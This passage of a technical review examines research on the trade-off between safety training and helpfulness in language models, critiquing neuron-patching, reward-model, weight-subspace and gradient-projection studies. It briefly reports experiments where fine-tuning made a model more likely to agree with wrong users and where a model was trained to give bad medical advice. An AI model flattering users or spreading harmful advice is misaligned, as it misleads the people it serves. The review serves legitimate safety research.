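The weaker link with reasoning suggests that the overlap between safety and helpfulness doesn't come entirely from neurons that change under any kind of training, since reasoning should have shared those neurons too. But the comparison is uneven, because the main safety and helpfulness datasets come from one collection of conversations and contain more than 42,000 training pairs each, whereas one of the reasoning datasets has only 984. If reasoning does depend on mostly different neurons, a conflict over shared neurons is unlikely to explain any damage that safety training does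 to it.

Chen and colleagues tested whether safety and helpfulness use the same neurons in opposite ways. They patched the 15,000 shared neurons in both directions between a model trained with DPO for safety and one trained with DPO for helpfulness. A higher harm score means less safe replies.

| Model | Activity copied | Change in harm score | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | from helpful model to safe model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
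| Llama 2 | from safe model to helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | from helpful model to safe model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral | from safe model to helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | from helpful model to safe model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | from safe model to helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all six cases, one objective gained and the other lost. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness trade off, which they call the alignment tax, because the two require different activity in the same neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version published in 2025, repeats this explanation.

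The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Both scores come from replies to Beavertails questions, which are designed to draw out harmful answers. A fuller answer is often both more helpful and more harmful, so the two scores would conflict however the network worked. Testing helpfulness on ordinary questions would have shown whether the conflict came from the neurons or from the choice of questions.

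The direction of the changes is also unsurprising. Training changed only the multipliers on neuron activity, so copying the activity of *every* feed-forward neuron would make one model behave exactly like the other. Copying the activity of the 15,000 shared neurons, which are among those that training changed most, should achieve much of the same effect. The experiment lacks a comparison with patching an equal number of neurons that only one objective changed strongly. If that had a similar effect, the result would not depend on the neurons being shared.

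Different activity is not necessarily incompatible either. If a neuron's average activity is 0.5 in the safe model and 0.3 in the helpful one, a value of 0.4 might serve both objectives well. The swaps are some evidence that good compromises exist. Copying safe activity into the helpful Mistral model cut its harm score by 11.9 points and its helpfulness score by only 1.1, whereas the opposite swap changed helpfulness by 7.3 points. The harm and helpfulness scales are not directly comparable, but the helpful model became much safer while keeping most of its helpfulness.

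### Reward models trained on one goal or both

A model trained on both objectives together is a better place to look for a harmful compromise. Tanwar and Atanasova studied such models, though theirs were reward models, which score replies instead of writing them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. For each pair of replies in the training data, the loss is

−log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply)

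where σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the better reply's lead grows.

They started with three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained three reward models from each, one on helpfulness data, one on harmlessness data and one on both, updating every weight. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models. The table shows each model's accuracy in picking the better reply, measured on held-out pairs of the same kind as its training data.

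| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

Training on both goals lowered accuracy in every case. In SmolLM2, however, the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two specialists shrank from about 6 points to 4 and then 1 as model size increased. Limited capacity would produce this pattern, which suggests that the conflict might be slight in the much larger models that companies deploy. There was no such trend in GPT-2, and three sizes are too few to settle the question.

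### How many neurons the two objectives share

For each model, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest average activity on that model's own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets had an intersection over union (IoU) of about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

The paper also reports that the shared neurons make up under 5% of all neurons, which does not fit these figures. In a model with 1,000 neurons, each set would contain 100. For an IoU of 50%, the sets would have to share about 67 neurons, or 6.7% of the total, out of 133 different neurons across both sets. If they shared only 50, or 5% of the total, the IoU would be 33%. Perhaps the reported 50% is the fraction of each set that is shared, in which case the shared neurons would make up close to 5% of the total.

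The random baseline of 30% is unusually high because the selected neurons cluster in the late layers, where two sets will often overlap by chance. If the neurons were spread evenly over the layers, the IoU expected by chance would be only about 5%. If the baseline and the observed overlap are both IoUs, a 1,000-neuron model would have about 46 shared neurons by chance, compared with 67 observed. The neurons' distribution across layers is therefore enough to explain roughly two-thirds of the sharing.

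Average activity is also a doubtful guide to importance. It can pick out neurons that are active on almost any text, and these would tend to appear in both sets because all three reward models start from the same base model. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of ranking on rows of weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking was highly reproducible, coming out almost the same with 8 text samples as with 128, but it failed to identify the rows that matter. Removing the 30% of rows it placed lowest raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about 140,000, compared with 98 when the same share was removed using a gradient-based ranking.

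Tanwar and Atanasova tested their choice of the most active neurons by switching them off. This damaged their reward models more than switching off random neurons or those with the largest change in activity, a selection method they adapted from Chen and colleagues. The selected neurons are clearly influential, but they may not be specific to helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Switching off the shared neurons

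Tanwar and Atanasova next set groups of neurons to zero in the mixed models. They tested the models on 8 harmlessness tasks, where average accuracy had been 61.0%, and 17 helpfulness tasks, where it had been 50.5%. The first column of figures below is based on the assumption that the IoU of 50% is correct.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
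| Shared | 6.7% | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | 3.3% | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 3.3% | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared group is twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of its greater effect but probably not all of it. Its neurons may also be more active, since a neuron near the cut-off is more likely to appear on only one of the two lists, and zeroing a very active neuron removes more from the network. A fair comparison would match the groups for both size and activity.

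The task-by-task results suggest that zeroing the shared neurons mostly made the models guess. In 17 of the tasks, the models choose between two replies, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy moved towards 50% in 16 of these tasks, from above or below. On one set of instruction-following tests, for instance, it rose from 22% to 36%, but this doesn't show better judgement, since more guessing would also raise the score. Because such rises offset the falls, the average drop of 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks understates the disruption. The average change on those tasks, counting rises and falls alike, was about 10 points.

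The same problem affects an earlier experiment with the specialists. Switching off the top neurons in the harmlessness models lowered harmlessness accuracy by about 12 points and slightly raised helpfulness accuracy. In the helpfulness models, it lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons for each objective inhibit the other. But each specialist scores far below 50% on many of the other objective's tasks, so almost any damage that makes it guess at random will raise its accuracy on those tasks.

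Switching off the neurons that only harmlessness selected changed accuracy by an average of −1.2 points, but the effect differed by type of task. Accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points on all five tasks where the model should prefer a refusal. It rose by 6 and 10 points on the two tasks where the model should prefer an answer, and it was already above 50% on both. The models had therefore become more inclined to favour answers. These unshared neurons seem to affect the balance between refusing and answering, which weakens the case that the conflict lies mainly in the shared neurons.

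Setting neurons to zero can also cause damage of its own. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, replaces a neuron's activity with its average because the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that neuron as input. The risk is greatest for neurons chosen for their high average activity. Tanwar and Atanasova also tried averages but rejected them because the results varied widely between runs. In the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B model, averaging left accuracy at 71.7%, close to the original 73.2%, while zeroing lowered it to 48.4%. In the 360-million-parameter version, however, averaging gave 6.7%, which is far below guessing and hard to explain. These results are too erratic to rely on, but zeroing itself could have done much of the damage.

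### Patching towards each specialist

Tanwar and Atanasova tested directly for opposed demands by copying activity from each specialist into the mixed model, one specialist at a time. On each task they recorded +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average is the directional agreement score.

| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
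|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, as a control for shared | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| Unshared | 0.375 | 0.03 |
| Random, as a control for unshared | 0.00 | 0.02 |

If every patch had some effect, a score of −0.50 means that the two specialists' activity pushed the mixed model in opposite directions in three out of four cases. Their activity in random neurons usually pushed it in the same direction. This is the best evidence in either study that shared neurons carry opposed preferences, because it compares two interventions on the same neurons and includes a control.

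The effect almost disappears on helpfulness tasks. A score of −0.04 means there are nearly as many agreements as disagreements, and the random control is only 0.13 higher. Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that shared neurons are "areas of representational conflict" therefore rests almost entirely on the harmlessness tasks. Even that evidence is limited. It covers eight tasks and six base models, but most of the tasks test whether the model prefers a refusal or an answer, so their results are likely to move together. The score also gives a change of a tenth of a point the same weight as a change of 20 points, so it doesn't measure how severe the conflict is.

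Patching between these models is riskier than it was in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the original weights stayed fixed. Here, training changed all the weights in each reward model separately, so a neuron's activity may have a somewhat different effect in the mixed model than in the specialist it came from. Starting from the same base model should limit this problem, and the random control should expose any general disruption. But the roles of the shared neurons may have changed more than those of random neurons.

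### The same neuron on different prompts

These neurons may carry opposed preferences, but the objectives would still be compatible if they needed different activity on *different* prompts. For example, a neuron could be active for a harmful request and inactive for a harmless one. The specialists had little chance to learn this because each trained on only one kind of conversation and could do well by preferring refusals, or answers, on almost every prompt.

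XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming, shows how indiscriminate the specialists became. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Reward model | Should prefer refusal | Should prefer answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75 |

The mixed models were less accurate than the better specialist on each half of the test, but far more accurate overall. Tanwar and Atanasova's main measure of lost behaviour cannot show this advantage. It is the percentage of comparisons the mixed model got right, out of those that *at least one* specialist got right, and it averages 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. If one specialist nearly always favours refusals and another nearly always favours answers, almost every XSTest comparison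 will count as one that a specialist got right, although neither specialist can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

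## Whether safety training occupies its own directions in weight space

Safety training usually changes almost every weight a little, so a list of important neurons can miss what is distinctive about the change. Two kinds of training could move the same weights in different directions. If safety training had its own directions, developers could protect them during later training, or keep safety training from moving weights along directions that matter for mathematics.

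### The main directions of an update

Subtracting a weight matrix before training from the same matrix after training gives the update, Δ. A layer multiplies its input x by its weights, so training changes the layer's output for that input by Δx. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the update into simple parts:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the update responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. The parts are ordered strongest first, so the first few give the update's main directions. The squared strengths add up to the update's total energy, which is also the sum of its squared entries.

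Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and safety training changes its weights by a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The strengths are 3 and 1, so the first output direction accounts for nine-tenths of the energy. A mathematics update has rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). *Projecting* it onto the main safety direction keeps the first row and sets the second to zero, which preserves 5/9 of its energy, or 56%. Projecting it onto a random output direction would preserve half on average, so the mathematics update overlaps with the main safety direction only slightly more than expected by chance.

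To compare two updates, researchers can take enough main output directions from each to cover a chosen share of its energy. The combinations of those directions form a subspace, and the mode subspace overlap (MSO) measures how far two subspaces coincide:

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the chosen directions, and k₁ and k₂ are the number of directions in each set. The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. In a layer with d outputs, random subspaces score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

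For example, suppose a layer has four outputs. One update writes to the first and second, and another writes to the first and to a direction halfway between the second and third. The squared cosines between the two updates' directions are 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the overlap is 1.5/2 = 0.75, compared with the 2/4 = 0.5 expected by chance.

### Testing the directions that safety training took

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, applied these measures to five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for safety directions in two updates. The alignment update is the difference between a developer's base model and its finished chat model. The researchers produced the safety-specific update by training base models on the harmless replies in Beavertails.

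They then fine-tuned the chat models and their own safety-trained models on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful replies, or on a mixture with 20% harmful examples. Before testing each model, they projected the new update into or out of the main safety directions. They measured utility as accuracy on GSM8K, a school-mathematics test, and used a judge model to rate the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5.

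Neither the mathematics update nor the harmful update had extra energy in the main safety directions. The share of energy that a projection preserved grew in line with the number of directions, whether they were the main safety directions or random ones.

The effects on behaviour were less even. The table, calculated from the published scores for the chat models, shows how much of fine-tuning's effect remained when the researchers kept only half of the directions.

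| Model | Mathematics gain, main half | Mathematics gain, random half | Added harm, main half | Added harm, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The main directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions changes behaviour strongly, and that the directions have no special link to safety. A weak link is still possible, because in four of the five models the advantage of the main directions is larger for harm than for mathematics. In Llama 2, it is 31 points for harm and 10 for mathematics. But the mathematics figures are imprecise, because in the largest Qwen model one percentage point of accuracy corresponds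 to 14 points in this table.

Training on the mixed data tested whether a projection can remove the harm and keep the gain in mathematics. In Llama 2, this training raised mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. A projection that kept half of the directions lowered these to 25% and 2.15, and keeping a random half did about as well, with 26% and 2.09. It is somewhat unclear which half the first projection kept, because the paper's text describes removing the main directions, but the table's caption and the pattern of its scores fit keeping them.

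A general breakdown of the models does not explain these results. The two smaller Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, hardly changed under any projection, and the models refused at most about 6% of benign prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of updates. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and alignment should both use it, since they push safety in opposite directions. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the harmful update was closest to the mathematics update. With the researchers' own safety training, the mathematics and safety updates were the closest pair. A Llama model trained for safety with DPO showed the same pattern.

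They conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model". They also argue that filtering updates by subspace is unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of utility.

Neither set of safety directions was ideal for this test. The researchers' own safety training lowered Llama 2's harm score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's chat model scored 1.74. The safety-specific directions therefore come from training that taught the model little about safety. The alignment update is too broad because it contains everything the developer taught the chat model, including how to follow instructions and solve problems, so some overlap with mathematics was to be expected.

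The weight measures also compare only the output directions, u, so two updates that write to the same outputs but respond to different inputs would still have an overlap of 1. Ponkshe and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the subspaces of the models' internal activity on mathematics and harmful prompts. These overlapped too, and the subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts were not always more alike than those for a harmful set and a mathematics set. But this comparison covers only the directions that prompts use most, and an update could still respond to directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

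### Removing capability directions from safety updates

Other researchers start from the capabilities they want to keep, and steer safety training away from them. Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), from Sun, Zhang and colleagues, does this with gradients over all the parameters:

1. Every few steps, compute one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful answers, drawn from 200 examples of each.
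2. Subtract from the second gradient its part along the first, and scale both to length 1. This gives two perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix U.
3. Replace each safety gradient g with g′ = g − U(Uᵀg), and take a step against g′.

As with PCGrad, a small step against the corrected gradient leaves the protected losses almost unchanged. But OGPSA corrects the safety gradient even when it agrees with the capability gradient and the uncorrected step would have improved the capability.

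Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 safety examples, first by fine-tuning on refusals and then with DPO. The table averages their results over four safety tests and six tests of general ability.

| Version | Qwen safety | Qwen utility | Llama safety | Llama utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 | 79.7 | 43.1 |
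| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 48.0 |
| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

OGPSA reduced the alignment tax from 5.1 points to 1.9 in Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 in Llama, with almost no change in average safety. Mixing in general examples protected utility about as well but reduced safety much more. Some individual safety results changed more than the average. In Llama, the refusal rate for toxic requests from real conversations fell from 59% to 46%, while refusals on a test of stereotypes rose.

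The paper's headline figure, the average of the percentage changes on each benchmark, is harder to interpret. In Qwen, OGPSA raised it from 34% to 43%. Most of that increase comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The original model scored only 3.3%, so a small absolute change is a very large percentage change.

Sun and colleagues attribute "a substantial part" of the tax to forgetting, in which safety gradients disturb parameters that support older skills. Their results fit this explanation, but the model may instead have learned to refuse or answer briefly, as the models in the CAST experiments seem to have done. The gradients on helpful and truthful answers would probably oppose that tendency too, so OGPSA could reduce the tax in either case.

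### Updates that ordinary text does not trigger

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect capabilities through the inputs to each layer. They run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and collect the inputs that each weight matrix W receives as the columns of a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

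(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same. Niu and colleagues call the updates with this property the *null space* of K.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and ordinary text activates only the first. Every column of K then has the form (a, 0). An update with the single row (0, c) changes nothing for ordinary text, because c is multiplied by zero. If a harmful request produces the input (1, 1), the same update changes the output by c. This may be the same output that mathematics training changes, so Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure could be high even though the update has no effect on ordinary text.

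Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) applies this idea in reinforcement learning. For each safety prompt, the model writes several answers and a classifier scores their safety. The gradient raises the probability of the answers that scored above average. NSPO then projects the gradient of each weight matrix onto the input directions that the general examples hardly use. Real text uses almost every direction a little, so NSPO keeps the directions in which the eigenvalue of KKᵀ, a measure of use, is below a threshold of 0.0005.

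The table averages the results over seven benchmarks of harmful requests and seven of general ability. W-DOOR, one of the rival methods, trains the model to refuse and to unlearn harmful answers without using a projection.

| Version | Qwen harmful answers | Qwen utility | Llama harmful answers | Llama utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 58.9 | 7.7% | 43.6 |
| W-DOOR | 3.8% | 42.5 | 6.3% | 40.8 |
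| NSPO | 3.2% | 59.1 | 3.1% | 43.0 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO reduced harmful answers by more than two-thirds with no loss of average utility. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered average utility slightly, mostly because the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 96% to 93%. The safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether the model wrongly refuses harmless ones.

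The same reinforcement learning without the projection made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Niu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which discourages changes to the model's probabilities for its answers. The penalty preserved general ability but removed much of the safety gain. However, they computed it on the safety prompts, where the model's answers need to change, so the result is weak evidence of how a penalty computed on ordinary text would perform.

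Using 2,000 general examples instead of 500 to compute the projection improved utility but weakened safety, and so did lowering the threshold. Both changes protect more input directions and leave fewer for safety training to use. NSPO thus found updates that barely reduced utility, but only a limited set of them.

### Comparing projections with a simple penalty

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared several projections with simpler methods for the reverse problem of keeping a model well behaved while it learns a new task. In each experiment, the researchers had a set of examples of good behaviour less than a quarter the size of the task data.

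Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while trying to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. The best methods were a KL penalty on about 300 examples of good behaviour, and DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. Adding the good examples to the training data did not help unless they were given extra weight, which made the model learn the task less well. Every method involved some trade-off between learning the task and preventing the spread.

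In the other experiment, Gemma-2-2b-it learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model improved at mathematics but also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Projecting each task gradient away from the gradient on the good examples worked best. The 95% confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs per method, so this is weak evidence that projection beats the KL penalty.

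Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the medical experiment and poorly in the mathematics one. It projects updates onto a subspace computed from the difference between an aligned model and its base model, the same kind of difference Ponkshe and colleagues used to compute their alignment directions. O-LoRA, which gives each objective its own perpendicular low-rank subspace, performed so badly that Azarbal and colleagues left it out of their plots. The more successful methods all used examples of the behaviour to be preserved and measured how an update would affect it.

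### Why these findings are compatible

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the directions that training took are specific to safety. OGPSA and NSPO require only that some direction improves safety with little loss of utility, and such a direction can exist even if the ones training took are not specific to safety.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. Raising either one makes the model safer, but raising x also makes it worse at mathematics. Ordinary safety training, which doesn't penalize the harm to mathematics, raises both equally, so its update points along (1, 1). That direction is not specific to safety, but raising y alone would make the model safer without affecting mathematics. Overlap between past updates is therefore evidence about the path that training took, and it doesn't rule out a direction that affects only safety.

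Ponkshe and colleagues tested filters built from the directions of earlier safety training, so their broader conclusion, that projections will generally reduce utility about as much as they reduce harm, goes beyond their experiments. SafeGrad, which compares gradients during training instead, prevented most of the harm with almost no loss of accuracy, though partly because of its loss function. But the result from Ponkshe and colleagues does count against tools such as Safe LoRA, which rely on the difference between an aligned model and its base model to isolate safety.

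### Whether a harmless direction stays harmless

A gradient describes the effect of one small step, but training takes thousands. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that fine-tuning can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and still curve into them. They study ordinary fine-tuning that damages safety, but the same mathematics would apply to safety training that damages utility.

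They assume that safety depends mainly on a few sensitive directions, in which a small movement changes the model's answers a great deal. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its curvature. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by about

−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg

If g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. But Hg, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, may have a component along them. If it does, movement in those directions grows with t². Near a safety optimum, damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴.

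Fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step doesn't move along the safety-sensitive direction. Suppose y is that direction, the safety loss is y²/2, and the fine-tuning loss is −x + xy. At x = y = 0 the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training starts by moving along x only. The slope along y equals x, so as x grows, training pushes y down. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2, which makes the safety loss about t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by about 16.

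Springer and colleagues present this law as an explanation for sudden failures of safety. But when the gradient points into a sensitive direction from the start, damage grows as t², which is far larger than t⁴ for short training times. A gradient that starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions therefore still has an advantage, though it may not last. The theorem applies only if Hg has a large enough component along the sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues did not measure this in a language model because it would take too much computation.

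Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on seven datasets and scored each finished update by how far it moved the model in sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, harmful data and narrowly bad advice generally gave higher scores than ordinary data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Fine-tuning also didn't always make the models less safe. Llama's harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.11 before LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems and 1.10 after.

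The argument against projection methods has a further gap, because the theorem describes ordinary gradient descent without projection. In the example, a method that removes the y part of *every* step keeps y at exactly zero, regardless of the loss's curvature. Projecting at every step can fail only if the sensitive directions change during training, and Springer and colleagues treat such changes as a minor correction in their proof.

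OGPSA offers some evidence that the changes matter in practice. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on refusals, its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 57.3. With OGPSA, the score was 63.0 when they recomputed the capability directions every 30 steps, but only 58.0 when they fixed the directions at the start. Outdated directions would explain this, but so would noise, because a fixed set relies on one small batch of examples while recomputing draws on many. *When Safety Routing Breaks* gives more direct evidence of movement, reporting that ordinary fine-tuning concentrates the sensitivity of safety in the late feed-forward layers.

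NSPO is less exposed to this problem. If every update satisfied ΔK = 0 exactly, the first layer's outputs on the 1,000 general examples would stay the same, so the second layer would receive the same inputs, and likewise for every later layer. The model's answers on those examples would not change however long training lasted. In practice, the threshold allows small changes, and the guarantee doesn't cover text that uses other input directions.

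## Predicting the size of a trade-off from an angle

Overlap between two objectives may suggest that safety training will reduce utility, but not by how much. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a formula for the amount. Its main input is the angle between two directions in the model's internal activity, not in its weights. A developer could measure this angle before any safety training.

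### Safety and capability as directions

At each layer, a model represents a position in the text as a list of d numbers, where d is the layer's width. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one unit-length direction v in this d-dimensional space, and that each capability, such as arithmetic or translation, has its own unit-length direction k. If training shifts this list by δ, safety changes by v·δ and the capability changes by k·δ.

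The *alignment tax rate* for one capability is the squared cosine of the angle α between the two directions:

τ = (v·k)² = cos² α

For several capabilities, the rate is the squared length of the projection of the safety direction v onto the subspace spanned by the capability directions. The rate is 0 if v is perpendicular to all of those directions and 1 if v lies in the subspace.

The theory represents the average effect of training over all prompts as a single shift. It assumes that effects are linear, so doubling the shift doubles its effect. The shift must also be small, with a length of at most B. This limit stands in for a KL penalty on changes to the model's answers. Young acknowledges that larger changes may rotate the safety and capability directions.

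### Deriving the frontier

With one capability, v splits into a part along k and a part along a perpendicular direction p:

v = cos α · k + sin α · p

The shift splits in the same way, into δ = c·k + y·p. Here c is the change in capability. Movement in any other direction would use up the budget without affecting either score. The safety gain is therefore

v·δ = c·cos α + y·sin α

The budget requires c² + y² ≤ B². For a given c, a larger y means more safety, so the best choice is y = √(B² − c²), which gives

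safety gain = c·cos α + sin α·√(B² − c²)

This curve is part of an ellipse. Safety reaches its maximum, B, when the shift points along v, and the capability then changes by c = B·cos α. Any smaller c lowers both scores, so the Pareto frontier runs from c = B·cos α to c = B.

The formula distinguishes the capability lost in a full safety step from the safety gain still available without changing capability. The latter is B·sin α, which can be large even when the directions conflict. At a cosine of −0.6, it is 80% of the full safety gain, and at −0.9 it is still 44%.

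### The tax rate cannot tell help from harm

The table compares a cosine of +0.6 with one of −0.6. In both cases sin α is 0.8 and the tax rate is 0.36.

| Shift | Cosine +0.6: safety, capability | Cosine −0.6: safety, capability |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along the safety direction | +B, +0.6B | +B, −0.6B |
| Best for safety with capability fixed | +0.8B, 0 | +0.8B, 0 |
| Straight along the capability direction | +0.6B, +B | −0.6B, +B |

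Making the model safer makes it more capable in the first case and less capable in the second. The tax rate is the same in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign.

The rate correctly determines how much safety is available with capability held fixed, which is B·√(1 − τ) in both cases. But at a cosine of +0.6, there is no reason to hold capability fixed, since doing so gives up 0.2B of safety and 0.6B of capability.

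Young overlooks the sign when interpreting high rates, although it distinguishes directions that agree from directions that oppose each other. The paper says a rate near 1 means that safety and capability point in nearly the same direction, and concludes that any safety gain comes at "nearly one-to-one capability cost". Young's frontier formula gives the opposite result, because when α is 0 it reduces to safety gain = c, so each unit of safety comes with a unit of capability. The conclusion holds only when the directions are nearly opposite. The revised version of March 2026 still takes a rate of 1 to mean that safety cannot improve without a loss of capability. It includes the sign in its frontier formula and in its results on conflicts between two safety objectives, but not in the tax rate.

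The mistake may come from using "safety direction" in two senses. Young discusses a dangerous capability that points the same way as the safety direction, so that removing the danger removes the capability. The safety direction in that example represents danger, and safety training moves the model in the opposite direction. The derivation requires v to be the direction in which safety improves, and if it is, the cosine between v and the dangerous capability is negative.

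*RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps the sign when it tracks how fine-tuning moves a model's activity along directions associated with refusal, and it treats movement against refusal as a particular indication of interference. Reporting the cosine for each capability instead of its square would be enough to keep the sign in Young's theory too.

Squaring would make sense if a capability were already at its peak, because moving along k in either direction would then reduce it, by an amount proportional to B²τ for a full safety step. But Young defines capability directions by the slope of performance, which is zero at a peak.

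In the first version of the paper, Young also draws a doubtful conclusion from the signs it does include. Young predicts that if better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, holding reasoning fixed would improve the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness. The frontier can't improve with the same budget, because every shift that leaves reasoning unchanged was also available without the restriction. For example, let the first coordinate be reasoning, with helpfulness at (0.6, 0.8) and harmlessness at (−0.6, 0.8). Holding reasoning fixed leaves the shift (0, B), which raises both by 0.8B. This removes the conflict, but a developer could have chosen the same shift without the restriction. The restriction could still help in practice if training would otherwise have found a worse compromise.

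### From an angle to a loss on a benchmark

Young proposes a test in which researchers measure the safety direction and several capability directions, compute each capability's tax rate, train the model for safety, and check whether the capabilities with the highest rates decline most. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the model's activity, could supply the directions. Young also predicts that when developers average a model's weights from before and after safety training, using different proportions for each layer will help most if the angle varies between layers.

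The first test needs correcting because it assumes that the loss is proportional to the tax rate τ, but in the derivation a full safety step changes the capability by B·cos α. Capabilities with cosines of −0.6 and −0.3 should therefore have losses in a 2 to 1 ratio, but their tax rates, 0.36 and 0.09, are in a 4 to 1 ratio. Ranking capabilities by τ still gives the right order if they all decline, but not if some improve.

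Giving every direction a length of 1 also discards how sensitive each capability is. Suppose a shift of one unit along a capability's direction k changes its benchmark by 10 points for one capability and 1 point for another. If their cosines with safety are −0.1 and −0.5, a safety step of one unit lowers the first benchmark by 1 point and the second by 0.5, although the second has a tax rate 25 times as high.

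The frontier also describes the best possible shift, which ordinary training may not find. The angle measured before training would be the same for full fine-tuning and for Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 LoRA correction, so it could not have predicted how much better LoRA preserved reasoning.

Young cites the large drop in reasoning found in *Safety Tax* as support and attributes it to a small angle between safety and reasoning. But nobody measured that angle, and inferring it from the drop makes the explanation circular. Young also expects arithmetic to overlap only incidentally with safety, which fits poorly with the 43-point fall on mathematics problems in the same study.

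### Testing angles by steering a model

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations at one layer as it generates text. This closely resembles the shift in Young's theory, so researchers can use it to test the geometry without the complications of training. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered with each direction that reliably changed its target behaviour, about 50 per model, and had a judge model score the effects on all the other behaviours.

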